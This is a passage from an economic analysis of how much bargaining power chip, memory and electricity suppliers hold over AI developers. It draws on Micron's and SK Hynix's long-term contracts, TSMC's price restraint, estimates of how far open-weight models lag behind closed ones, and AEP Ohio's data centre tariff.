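Rubinstein's model of impatience, in which the side that loses less by waiting gets the larger share, can combine the two. The monthly losses in this table are made up, but they show how much the answer depends on which event comes first.

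| Situation | OpenBrain's monthly loss | ASML's monthly loss | OpenBrain / ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is close and nobody can replace ASML | 10% | 1% | 9 / 91 |
| A rival is close and OpenBrain is building a replacement | 10% | 10% | 50 / 50 |
| OpenBrain's lead is safe and nobody can replace ASML | 1% | 1% | 50 / 50 |
| OpenBrain's lead is safe and it is building a replacement | 1% | 10% | 91 / 9 |

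Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on both parts of his premise. With a safe lead alone, OpenBrain gets only half of the gains, because ASML is still the only seller and is in no hurry either.

The formula also leaves out what ASML gains by waiting. Once a second developer catches up, the two will bid the price of ASML's machines up to the full 100. If ASML loses 1% a month by waiting, 100 in six months is worth about 94 now, so OpenBrain would have to offer about that much to get a deal today. If ASML loses 10% a month because a replacement is on the way, 100 in six months is worth only about 53 now.

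This means Davidson's argument can hold even if the lead is much longer than his six months. Suppose OpenBrain and ASML are equally patient and would otherwise split the gains equally. If ASML loses 2% a month by waiting, the threat to wait for a second buyer improves its terms as long as that buyer will arrive within about 34 months. OpenBrain would need a lead of nearly three years to ignore the threat, unless it could replace ASML sooner.

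### How large the lead is

Current leads are much shorter than that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each of the best open-weight models' lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

An open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among the earlier releases Raschka lists, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind.

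The gap is wider for some skills. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the models on an index from Epoch AI. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had reached 171 by October, although Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

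A factory owner may care more about how well open-weight models handle physical tasks than about their general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trail the frontier by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and May 2026. Reasoning about photos is very different from running a production line, but the result suggests that an open-weight model may be a weaker fallback for physical work than the general scores imply.

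ASML, though, would be waiting for the second-best developer to catch up, which could be another company with a closed model, and the gaps between closed models are smaller. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If 8 points corresponds to about four months, Anthropic's new 5-point lead was about two and a half months. That conversion is rough because the pace of improvement varies.

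Different tests also give different rankings. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi above GPT-6 Astra in October and behind only Opus 5.5. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, charges half what Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. This discount is much smaller than the 22-fold price difference between MiniMax and an earlier Claude model, roughly as you'd expect for a closer substitute.

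The public models of 2026 offer little support for the premise of a lasting lead. Three companies are within a few months of one another, and if ASML had to wait for a second developer now, the wait would probably be shorter than six months.

This is inconclusive, partly because the scores cover only publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and in Kokotajlo's scenario OpenBrain keeps its best AI private.

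A short lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. At ten times today's pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. ASML would still wait only three months for a second buyer, but OpenBrain would have much better AI engineers working on a replacement in the meantime. That is why Davidson's list includes both the size of the jump in AI and the length of the monopoly.

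A lead of even a few months can earn money if a developer keeps paying to renew it. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and many users pay for the most capable model.

### How fast AI could replace physical assets

An asset owner's power lasts only as long as the asset is hard to replace. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to estimate how quickly automated industry could copy itself.

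Proponents of this view expect AI to direct human workers first. Better-directed workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. This stage should benefit asset owners, because AI would be using their existing plants and staff. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots and factories.

To estimate the speed of this second stage, they divided the value of American manufacturers' physical capital by the value those manufacturers add in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion can produce $1 billion of new plant a year, it copies itself in about a year. For 2022 they used $5.4 trillion of capital and $2.6 trillion of value added, so manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much plant as it already has.

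Davidson and Hadshar printed both figures in billions instead of trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio. For 2022, CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the capital at $5.464 trillion, and Opportimes (2026) puts value added at $2.650 trillion. Value added has since risen to an annual rate of $3.168 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026). But capital grew as well, and in the 2023 figures it still equals about two years of value added.

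The ratio is crude. It treats all the value manufacturers add as new plant, but they also make food, medicines and cars, and have to replace worn-out machines. On the other hand, it ignores compounding. If each new factory started producing at once, capital would grow at a continuous rate of about 48% a year and double in about 17 months.

After making their own adjustments, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less. They consider it a small problem that complex factories often take more than a year to build. The ratio also leaves out the cost of human labour, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for that. Very capable AI managing the machines might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

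They also calculated how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself, but give this method less weight. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would produce $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back down to about a year or less.

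The two methods agree, but Forethought's conclusion is less definite. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". Damon Binder, a researcher who used data on what each industry buys from the others, said on Forethought's podcast that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions.

If robot-run plant started very small, one doubling wouldn't replace much. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The table uses a middle value of three doublings and shows how many years robot-run plant would need to match the value of all US manufacturing capital in 2023.

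| Time for the first doubling | Starting with 1% ($57 billion) | Starting with 10% ($568 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| One year | 4.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Two years | 9.3 years | 6.3 years |

On these numbers, manufacturers as a group would stay important for about two to nine years after robots could do all the physical work, much longer than the six months in the ASML argument. But this range is weak evidence about any one manufacturer, because a developer that wants an ordinary factory can probably already rent or buy a substitute.

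ASML's position is different because others are held back by not knowing how to make its machines, rather than by a lack of money or floor space. Average figures for manufacturing can't show how quickly AI would work that out. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. The only public attempt it found to combine a detailed engineering plan with explicit assumptions about AI was Binder's design for a solar power system that could double in weeks. Neither Kokotajlo's "less than six months" nor Davidson's "many months" comes with an engineering estimate of that kind.

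The fast estimates also assume a good deal of cooperation. Davidson and Hadshar think the early doublings could be quick partly because they expect people to convert existing plants to making robots at first. The owners of those plants can ask to be paid for them. If they refused to cooperate, the robot industry would have to start from a smaller base, and in the table, starting with 1% instead of 10% adds between eight months and three years.

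Factory owners are likely to have the most bargaining power early on, before robots have built many new factories. Each factory that agrees to make robots brings closer the time when developers no longer need it. Its owner may still agree, because a competitor will take the contract otherwise. An owner that wanted safety terms would have to get them into a long contract early, because developers would need its factory less over time.

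### Products that are hard to leave

Developers may not need a lasting lead to do well. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur consider a runaway lead highly implausible and expect the price of a model's output to fall towards the cost of running it. They still think developers can do well by selling complete products that customers find hard to leave.

They are even more pessimistic than Garicano and Saa-Requejo about selling model output alone. Companies will have invested an estimated $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5%, slightly above the 2–4% that airlines typically keep, they would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy's current annual output.

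Narayanan and Kapur looked at earlier industries that had to build expensive infrastructure. Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines mostly ended up with thin profits, while the businesses that used them gained a great deal. The exceptions were cloud computing, whose providers made it hard for customers to leave, and TSMC, which came close to a monopoly in advanced chips. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar disagrees about the cause and mainly blames regulation for the low profits of railways, power and telecoms companies. If Kshirsagar is right, this history is a weaker guide to AI companies, at least until governments regulate their prices.

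Business software has been much more profitable, with gross margins of 75% or more for decades. An AI product can become hard to leave, as business software can. It accumulates a company's documents, custom workflows and records of past work, and employees get used to it and may lose the skill of working without it. Developers can also tie customers in with multi-year contracts and prepaid credits. They may learn from customers' data too, although most businesses have been reluctant to allow this. The extreme case is a "digital worker" that works in every team and remembers how everything is done. Narayanan and Kapur describe it as an employee the company effectively cannot fire, unless someone has built in a way to move its knowledge elsewhere.

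Narayanan and Kapur, replying directly to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, largely agree that chipmakers and businesses that use AI will gain. But they object to the assumption that developers will only ever sell models. OpenAI already earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT rather than from selling access to its models.

Being locked in could be very costly for a factory. The plant owner in the earlier example gets 75 of the 100 it creates with a developer, as long as it could earn 70 during a dispute by using a rival's model on part of the line. If the whole line depends on one developer's system a few years later, switching would be worth only 10 after the cost of retesting. If a dispute then stops production and costs the owner 10% a month, while the developer has thousands of other customers and loses 2%, the owner becomes the more impatient side and its share falls to about 17.

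Factories may also suit developers' preferred pricing method, charging for results. Narayanan and Kapur think developers are unlikely to charge this way soon, because outcomes are hard to measure and easy to manipulate. If a developer charges for each customer complaint it resolves, customers can pack several problems into one complaint, and the developer can close complaints without fixing anything. But many factories already track scrap, downtime and units per hour, so a developer could ask for a percentage of the savings there sooner than it could in an office.

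Frontier developers' hold on their customers has limits. Much of the data that would tie a customer to a developer sits in older systems from companies such as SAP and Salesforce. Open standards could make it easy to replace one AI agent with another, and experienced buyers will insist on being able to take their data with them. Microsoft and Google can include AI in software that businesses already pay for, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily match. If they do, customers could be locked in without the frontier developers getting most of the money.

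Asset owners are in the strongest bargaining position before they install a model, when several developers want the contract. They can still negotiate future prices, access to their own records and help with moving to another system. After installation, an owner can keep a second model running on part of its production line. This costs money every month and will look like a waste while relations are good, but without it the owner may have to stop production to find out whether it could carry out a threat to leave.

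## Chips and memory: what scarce suppliers have charged and demanded

In 2026 the world's plants could not make enough advanced chips and memory to meet demand. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron raised memory prices by 65–90% in the first quarter, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*. TSMC, which has a clear technical lead in advanced processors, asked its customers for roughly 5–10% more. You would expect the reverse, since a company with no close rival should be able to raise prices more than three companies that compete with each other.

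### Who bargains with whom

ASML sells to memory makers as well as to TSMC. Micron, for example, recently signed a multi-year supply agreement with ASML. TSMC asks the cloud companies about their plans but mostly bargains with processor designers such as Nvidia and Apple.

Chip designers such as Nvidia buy high-bandwidth memory and mount it beside their data-centre processors. Cloud companies also need ordinary memory and storage for their servers, and they negotiate for much of it themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that four large cloud companies were among the customers that had signed Micron's new long-term contracts.

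AI developers usually deal only with the cloud companies, but in autumn 2025 SK Hynix and Samsung each signed a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to supply its Stargate data-centre project, according to TechSpot. Still, most of the extra money that memory makers collected in 2026 came from cloud companies and device makers. Developers paid it only to the extent that the cloud companies passed it on.

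### Micron's sixteen contracts

Micron's terms are the best documented. On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron announced 16 "strategic customer agreements" (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026). Four are with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the rest with smaller companies in the car industry. The agreements typically run for five years, to the end of 2030, though those with car companies generally last three. They cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM (the working memory in computers and phones) and a third of its flash storage.

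All of these agreements are take-or-pay contracts. In the largest ones, the price of existing products usually can't rise above the market price of the second quarter of 2026 or fall below a fixed floor. Micron expects such agreements to eventually cover half or more of its revenue.

The cap protects buyers less than it might seem to. Micron's DRAM prices had just risen by a little over 60% in a single quarter, and its flash prices by about 85%. Roughly $16 billion of the $17.6 billion increase in Micron's quarterly revenue came from charging more for the same chips. The cap also applies only to existing products, so Micron can negotiate a higher price for each new generation of memory, and AI buyers tend to want the newest.

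The price cap still protected buyers against further increases. PC Gamer's *TSMC admits it's 'jealous' of memory chipmakers' margins* mentioned a forecast that memory prices would rise by as much as a further 50% in the third quarter. If they rose by the full 50%, a customer already paying the capped price would pay $100 for memory that cost buyers without a cap $150.

Micron put the minimum payments at about $100 billion over the remaining term for 14 of the 16 contracts, and S&P Global (2026) described this as the minimum Micron can enforce. At the latest quarter's prices and volumes, the share of output under contract would bring in about $9.6 billion a quarter, or $172 billion over the 18 quarters to the end of 2030. The guaranteed minimum is about 58% of that, which suggests a floor price of roughly 58% of the latest quarter's price. The floor price would be lower if the contracted volumes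 grow over time, and somewhat higher if the two contracts left out of the $100 billion are large.

Both sides are protected against a swing in prices, but Micron would still earn a high margin at the price floor. Even at 58% of recent prices, its gross margin would be about 74% if its costs stayed the same. Micron itself says only that the floor gives it a margin well above its best quarter in any boom before 2026.

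Micron's customers are also providing $22 billion in security, about $18 billion in cash and the rest in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. S&P Global notes that Micron can spend the cash because the deposits are unrestricted. Micron will return most of the money in the second half of the term.

Memory makers had reason to want deposits because customers might cancel long-term deals. The Korea Times (2026) reported in May that executives and investors were still asking how to prevent this. Samsung stressed that its latest contracts were "binding", unlike earlier ones. A customer that cancels a Micron contract forfeits its deposit, according to Fortune.

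The deposits equal about 22% of the minimum payments. If losing them were the only penalty, a customer would gain by cancelling once it could buy the same memory elsewhere for less than 78% of the floor price. Micron could also sue for the rest of the money, so prices would probably have to fall further. But the deposits will protect Micron less in the later years, when it will have returned much of the cash and new plants are most likely to bring prices down.

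These terms partly protect Micron against hold-up. Micron plans to spend about $27 billion on plants and equipment in its 2026 financial year, and a new memory plant is worth little if the buyers disappear. Like the utility that wants a commitment before it builds a substation, Micron would have good reason to ask for take-or-pay terms even if it had no more bargaining power than its customers, so the level of its prices is better evidence of its power than these terms are.

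Memory suppliers' pricing power extends beyond AI companies. Micron's gross margin was 83% in the division that sells to large cloud companies and 87% in the one that sells to makers of phones and PCs. The shortage comes largely from AI, but other memory buyers are also paying higher prices.

### The memory makers' alternative

Demand from phone and PC makers strengthens memory makers' bargaining position against AI buyers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that a given amount of high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much of a plant's capacity as ordinary DRAM. To earn the same revenue from each silicon wafer, a plant owner therefore has to charge about three times as much per gigabyte for high-bandwidth memory. If the price of ordinary DRAM rises by $1 a gigabyte, the price of high-bandwidth memory has to rise by about $3 for it to remain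 as attractive to make, ignoring differences in other costs.

High-bandwidth memory used to be more profitable than ordinary memory, which gave memory makers a reason to expand its production. By March 2026, margins on ordinary memory had matched, and in some cases passed, those in existing high-bandwidth memory contracts. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI buyers would probably have to pay more than the contracted price to get additional supply.

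A memory maker can keep selling ordinary DRAM at a very high margin while it negotiates price with Nvidia, whereas Nvidia can't ship a processor without the memory. The memory maker's alternative therefore counts in full during the negotiation.

### What "sold out through 2029" means

SK Hynix announced on its October 2026 earnings call that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and high-bandwidth memory through 2029. That total includes deals still under negotiation, according to Kwon and Park (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. The company had signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, including large cloud companies, for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. As with Micron, prices follow the market within agreed limits and customers provide deposits. Some customers have asked for terms longer than the usual five years.

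SK Hynix plans to keep the contracted share of its capacity at about the same level and use the rest flexibly, according to Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*. That lets it charge more if the shortage gets worse, but leaves nearly half of its output without a guaranteed buyer if demand falls.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that SK Hynix was sold out through 2029 and that Micron had presold at least $150 billion of memory, according to *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026). If that figure is comparable with the $100 billion from June, Micron kept signing contracts quickly. Customers have reportedly booked most of Samsung's memory capacity through 2029 as well (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked*).

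Demand figures may be inflated during a shortage. SK Hynix says customers are asking for more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it can supply, but a buyer that expects to receive half of what it orders may order double, or place the same order with two suppliers. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, described a similar problem in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He believed each customer was telling the truth about its needs, but said that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of the data centres that are supposed to receive its chips. A signed contract with a deposit is much stronger evidence of demand than a request.

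Investors are less confident than the order books suggest. SK Hynix made a record operating profit of $62.1 billion in the third quarter, about 80% of its revenue. Yet its shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Shareholders feared that delays in building data centres and doubts about returns would slow spending on AI, and take-or-pay terms give a supplier little protection if the customer runs out of money.

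### TSMC's smaller increases

TSMC and Micron had almost the same revenue in their spring quarters, which makes them easy to compare.

| | Micron, quarter to May 2026 | TSMC, quarter to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41.5 billion | $40.2 billion |
| Gross margin | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Operating margin | 81.2% | 60.3% |
| Price increases | Just over 60% for DRAM and about 85% for flash, in one quarter | About 5–10%, as reported by Culpium |

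*TSMC does not rule out price rises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, ruled out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" price increases but not increases in general. Wei told shareholders that he would "like" to raise prices.

Culpium's sources put TSMC's price increases at 5–10%. The increases apply to its 7-nanometre chips and every newer generation, which together bring in about three quarters of its wafer revenue. Culpium expected them to affect close to $70 billion of sales in the second half of 2026, which would bring TSMC between $3 billion and $7 billion more over those six months. By comparison, higher prices brought Micron about $16 billion in three months.

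PC Gamer, citing Nikkei Asia, also reported increases of 5–10% but dated them to the start of 2027. It added that customers would pay a premium of 10–15% for high-performance chips beyond the number they had forecast. It's unclear whether the two reports describe the same increase.

TSMC could become as profitable as a memory maker with price increases far smaller than those Huang promised would not happen. It spends about $32 on production for every $100 of revenue. If it doubled all its prices and sold the same number of chips, its gross margin would rise to about 84%, close to Micron's. A fourfold increase would take it to 92%.

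The 5–10% also understates how much more customers are paying per wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC Addresses Speculations of a 20% Wafer ASP Increase* (2026) reported that an analyst on TSMC's January earnings call noted that its average wafer price might rise by around 20% for a second year running. Huang replied that each new generation of chips has its own price. This pricing lets TSMC earn more from the AI boom without announcing a large price rise, though customers who move to a newer generation also get a better chip for the extra money.

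### Choosing who gets the chips

When a supplier charges less than its buyers would pay, it has to decide which buyers go without. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" for this reason. They estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, with most of the rest going to phones and ordinary computer processors. They projected that AI's share would rise to 86% in 2027. The shortage is speeding up the move to the next generation that some phone makers were already making.

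Small changes in wafer allocation matter a great deal to AI companies. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving 5% of the wafers meant for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or about 300,000 of Google's AI chips. Moving 25% would be enough for about 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million of Google's chips. In both cases, the memory for the extra chips would still have to be secured separately.

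TSMC's choice between Nvidia and Google also affects which developers can get computing power, since Anthropic uses Google's chips. There's no sign that TSMC favours one developer over another. Chiam and colleagues say it prefers AI customers for commercial reasons, because their chips are larger and sell for more, and AI has driven most of its growth. But a supplier that allocates scarce chips could hurt a particular customer without changing its prices.

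### Why TSMC has held back

Wei explained TSMC's pricing in terms of trust. He said TSMC wants its customers to succeed and that they could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase. You'd expect the head of a company to tell its customers this, so his claim needs checking against what TSMC and the memory makers have done.

Wei's claim about survival is doubtful for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that one wafer yields about six Rubin processors. If a wafer costs $20,000, the silicon in each processor costs a little over $3,000, and quadrupling the wafer price would add about $10,000. That would be a painful increase, but these processors sell for tens of thousands of dollars and demand exceeds supply. The claim is more convincing for phone makers. TSMC could in principle charge AI customers more than phone makers, and the reported premium on extra high-performance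 orders looks like a small step in that direction.

Repeated dealing is a better explanation. According to Wei, a customer needs about five years to learn a new TSMC process, try out test chips, and reach full production. He quoted a customer as saying that choosing a chipmaker isn't like buying milk from 7-Eleven, where you can try another brand the next day. Once a customer has spent years designing for TSMC's process, TSMC could demand better terms because the customer can't switch quickly. But if TSMC did this once, customers would be far more reluctant to commit to its next process.

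Ordinary memory is closer to a commodity. Three companies make it to common standards, and a buyer can mix their products. A memory maker that kept its prices low in 2026 would have little assurance that buyers would stay loyal in the next glut. The business is also boom-and-bust, which gives memory makers more reason to earn what they can while a shortage lasts.

High-bandwidth memory is a useful test because it falls between the two. Its makers work closely with Nvidia and agree prices in advance. If close relationships restrain prices, its price should have risen less than that of ordinary memory, and in early 2026 that seems to have happened. But annual contracts would produce the same pattern for a while, because their prices adjust late. SK Hynix has now settled its 2027 prices, which would be more informative if they became public.

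A second possible reason is that high prices would send money to TSMC's competitors, because customers could respond by helping Intel or Samsung catch up. This probably matters, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't explain everything. TSMC's operating profit is about $97 billion a year, and doubling its prices would add about $160 billion a year if nobody bought less. If it did that for five years and then lost every customer for good, it would roughly break even. At a discount rate of 10%, the extra income would be worth about $610 billion today, and the profits lost after the fifth year about $600 billion. Growth would raise both figures, but it would raise the loss somewhat more than the gain.

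So the fear of rivals would hold TSMC back only if it expected to lose most of its business, or if customers would cut their orders sharply before the five years were up. TSMC is also less worried about competition in some areas than this theory suggests. Wei welcomed Intel's growing business in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, because TSMC's own packaging shortage was limiting its customers' growth. TSMC can sell more wafers when other companies can package them.

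The last explanation for TSMC's lower prices is that it wants the AI market to grow. Chips for AI and other high-performance computing already make up 66% of its revenue, and Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030. Memory makers also depend on AI, but they raised prices anyway. The difference may be partly that TSMC's stronger position gives it more reason to keep prices down. It makes most of the advanced processors, so it would bear most of the lost sales if high prices slowed the market. A memory maker that raises its prices keeps all of the extra revenue but shares the lost sales with two competitors.

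Whichever of these reasons explains TSMC's restraint, I think the restraint could weaken, and it may already be weakening. Culpium's sources said TSMC's leaders had been telling sales staff since early 2026 to find ways to charge more, after watching the memory makers' profits rise.

### Shares and warrants

Suppliers sometimes pay to win customers. In October 2025 AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI processors, announced that OpenAI would install six gigawatts of its chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it buys more processors and as AMD's share price passes targets that rise to $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

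The warrant works like a very large discount that AMD pays in shares. AMD was far behind Nvidia in AI processors and badly wanted a leading developer to use its products, which would help convince other buyers. Micron's contracts contain nothing similar, and there the customers pay the deposits. The shortage of AI computing power helped the owners of the scarcest plants most, while a chip designer with a strong rival still had to offer OpenAI a good deal.

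Other suppliers have bought stakes in developers. Samsung and SK Hynix took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Micron and Anthropic Forge Strategic Partnership to Advance AI Data Centers*. The round valued the company at $965 billion, so its investors together bought less than 7%. Wei said in July that TSMC had so far stayed out of investing in its customers' customers. TSMC's board departed from that by approving up to $500 million each for Anthropic and OpenAI, but at Anthropic's May valuation $500 million would buy about 0.05%.

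Stakes of this size give suppliers a small share of a developer's growth and very little control. They are also unlikely to affect prices much. SK Hynix had revenue of about $78 billion in the third quarter, so a 1% change in its prices would change its quarterly revenue by nearly $800 million.

ASML got a much larger share of a much smaller developer, the French company Mistral. In September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. Mistral doesn't buy chip-printing machines, and the two companies presented the deal as a way to use Mistral's models in ASML's products and research. ASML bought its influence with cash rather than by threatening to withhold machines, and the stake gives it no say over OpenAI or Anthropic.

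### Who keeps the money

Owners of scarce plants can get very favourable prices, and the memory makers have used price floors to make some of the gain last. Micron expects supply to improve gradually in 2028, while SK Hynix thinks the shortage could continue through 2030. If Micron is right, its price floors will outlast the worst of the shortage by two years or more. Even so, SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has called memory prices "abnormally high" and said there are limits to how far they can rise.

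TSMC has charged less than it could have, but while computing power is short, most of the savings are likely to stay with chip designers and cloud companies. Nvidia pays TSMC's price and sells processors to cloud companies that can't get enough of them, and those companies rent them to developers who can't get enough either. Nvidia and the cloud companies can therefore each charge what their own buyers will pay. A developer will see little of the savings unless it designs its own chips or bargains directly with the plants.

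## Electricity: grids, power stations and turbine makers

The companies that own the power grid haven't raised their prices the way memory makers did, mostly because the law doesn't let them. Otherwise, electricity looks like an even stronger asset than memory, because a data centre can't run without it and can't be moved to another grid once it's built.

The companies a data centre depends on for electricity differ a lot in how freely they can bargain. A regulated utility owns the local wires, has a legal duty to serve customers in its territory, and needs a state commission to approve its prices. An independent generator owns power stations and can sell to whoever offers the best deal. Turbine makers sell the machines that new gas-fired power stations need, and when their factories are full, they also sell places in the production queue.

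### From application to connection

AEP Ohio is the largest utility in Ohio. A company that wants it to supply a large data centre must first control a site and specify how much power it will need. It then pays for an engineering study, which costs $100,000 for a project of 100 megawatts or more. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the utility tries to finish the study within 45 days, or 60 if the project needs upgrades to regional high-voltage lines.

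The customer then has 60 days to sign two agreements. The first requires it to reimburse the full construction cost if it cancels before connection or delays the project by more than a year. The second sets the terms of service, including a minimum bill that starts once the lines are ready.

These agreements cover delivery. The customer chooses separately where its electricity comes from, and many large buyers sign long-term purchase contracts with power station owners.

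### What a 100-megawatt customer owes

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in 2023, citing limits on its grid, and in May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) to approve stricter terms for them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google backed one proposed settlement, along with the power producer Constellation and a manufacturers' group. The commission instead adopted a settlement backed by AEP Ohio, the commission's own staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart (PUCO, 2025). Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the technology companies' version would have shifted more of the cost onto households.

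The new terms apply to new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. Contracts cover a build-up period of up to four years, plus another eight years. Under the formula in the tariff book that AEP Ohio (2026) issued for September, a customer that contracts for 100 megawatts must pay for at least 82.5, which is 57.5 plus the 25 megawatts above 75. This is slightly less than the 85% of contracted capacity that people usually give as the minimum.

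Suppose the customer has finished its build-up period but uses only half of its 100 megawatts. If it connects at high voltage, it pays $6.74 a month in transmission charges for each kilowatt billed, plus $26,800 in fixed charges. The table compares its bill with those of other customers that reserve 100 megawatts and use 50. The bills exclude the charge for electricity itself, taxes and smaller surcharges.

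| Customer | Megawatts billed | Monthly bill | Initial contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre | 82.5 | $583,000 | 8 years plus a build-up of up to 4 |
| Data centre that signed before the tariff | 60 | $411,000 | As originally agreed |
| Other industrial customer | 60 | $411,000 | At least 1 year |

All three pay the same $6.74. A new data centre's bill is higher mainly because it has to pay for more of the capacity it reserves, and it has to keep paying for much longer. About $219,000 of its monthly bill is for capacity it doesn't use.

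At current rates, and with the slowest build-up the tariff allows, the minimum payments total about $77 million over 12 years. The customer must provide half of that, roughly $38 million, as a guarantee or collateral when it signs. Customers are exempt if they have strong credit ratings and more than ten times that amount in cash, which is easier for a large cloud company than for a young AI developer.

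The exit fee is three years of minimum payments, or about $21 million. But a customer with a four-year build-up can't exit until it has completed nine years of the contract, when only three years of payments remain, so leaving early saves it nothing on the minimum bill.

These sums are small for an AI company. Suppose the data centre holds $3 billion of chips that lose their value over five years. Each month the chips sit idle would cost $50 million, so less than seven weeks of delay would cost as much as the whole 12-year minimum. A developer in a hurry would pay several times the regulated price to connect sooner. A utility free to bargain could charge that much, but AEP Ohio can't.

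The low price mostly benefits whoever already has a connection. AEP Ohio's rules discourage customers from reselling their connections at a profit. A customer can ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but both customers must attest that no money has changed hands beyond certain costs. The rules don't limit what a cloud company can charge an AI developer for computers in a building that already has power. As with TSMC's restraint on chip prices, much of the benefit is likely to stay with the cloud company.

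### The requests that disappeared

Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of 30 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. That is about three times New York City's peak demand. Customers later requested formal studies for only 13 gigawatts of projects. By February 2026 they had signed for 5.6 gigawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

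AEP Ohio credits the tariff with filtering out speculative projects. This is plausible for the first drop, because a serious developer is unlikely to abandon a data centre over a $100,000 study. The fall from 13 to 5.6 gigawatts is harder to interpret, because customers at that stage had to accept the long contract and provide collateral, and some may have taken real projects elsewhere.

Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warned that a state that asks for too much can lose a data centre project. Before construction, the developer can still choose another utility's grid. But other utilities have also been seeking stricter terms. EPRI, a power industry research institute, noted that Dominion had proposed a minimum contract of 14 years for very large customers in Virginia.

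AEP Ohio has plenty of customers. It had already signed contracts for 12.2 gigawatts before the tariff, bringing the total to 17.9 gigawatts. Peak demand from all its Ohio customers has been between 8 and 10.5 gigawatts in recent years, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

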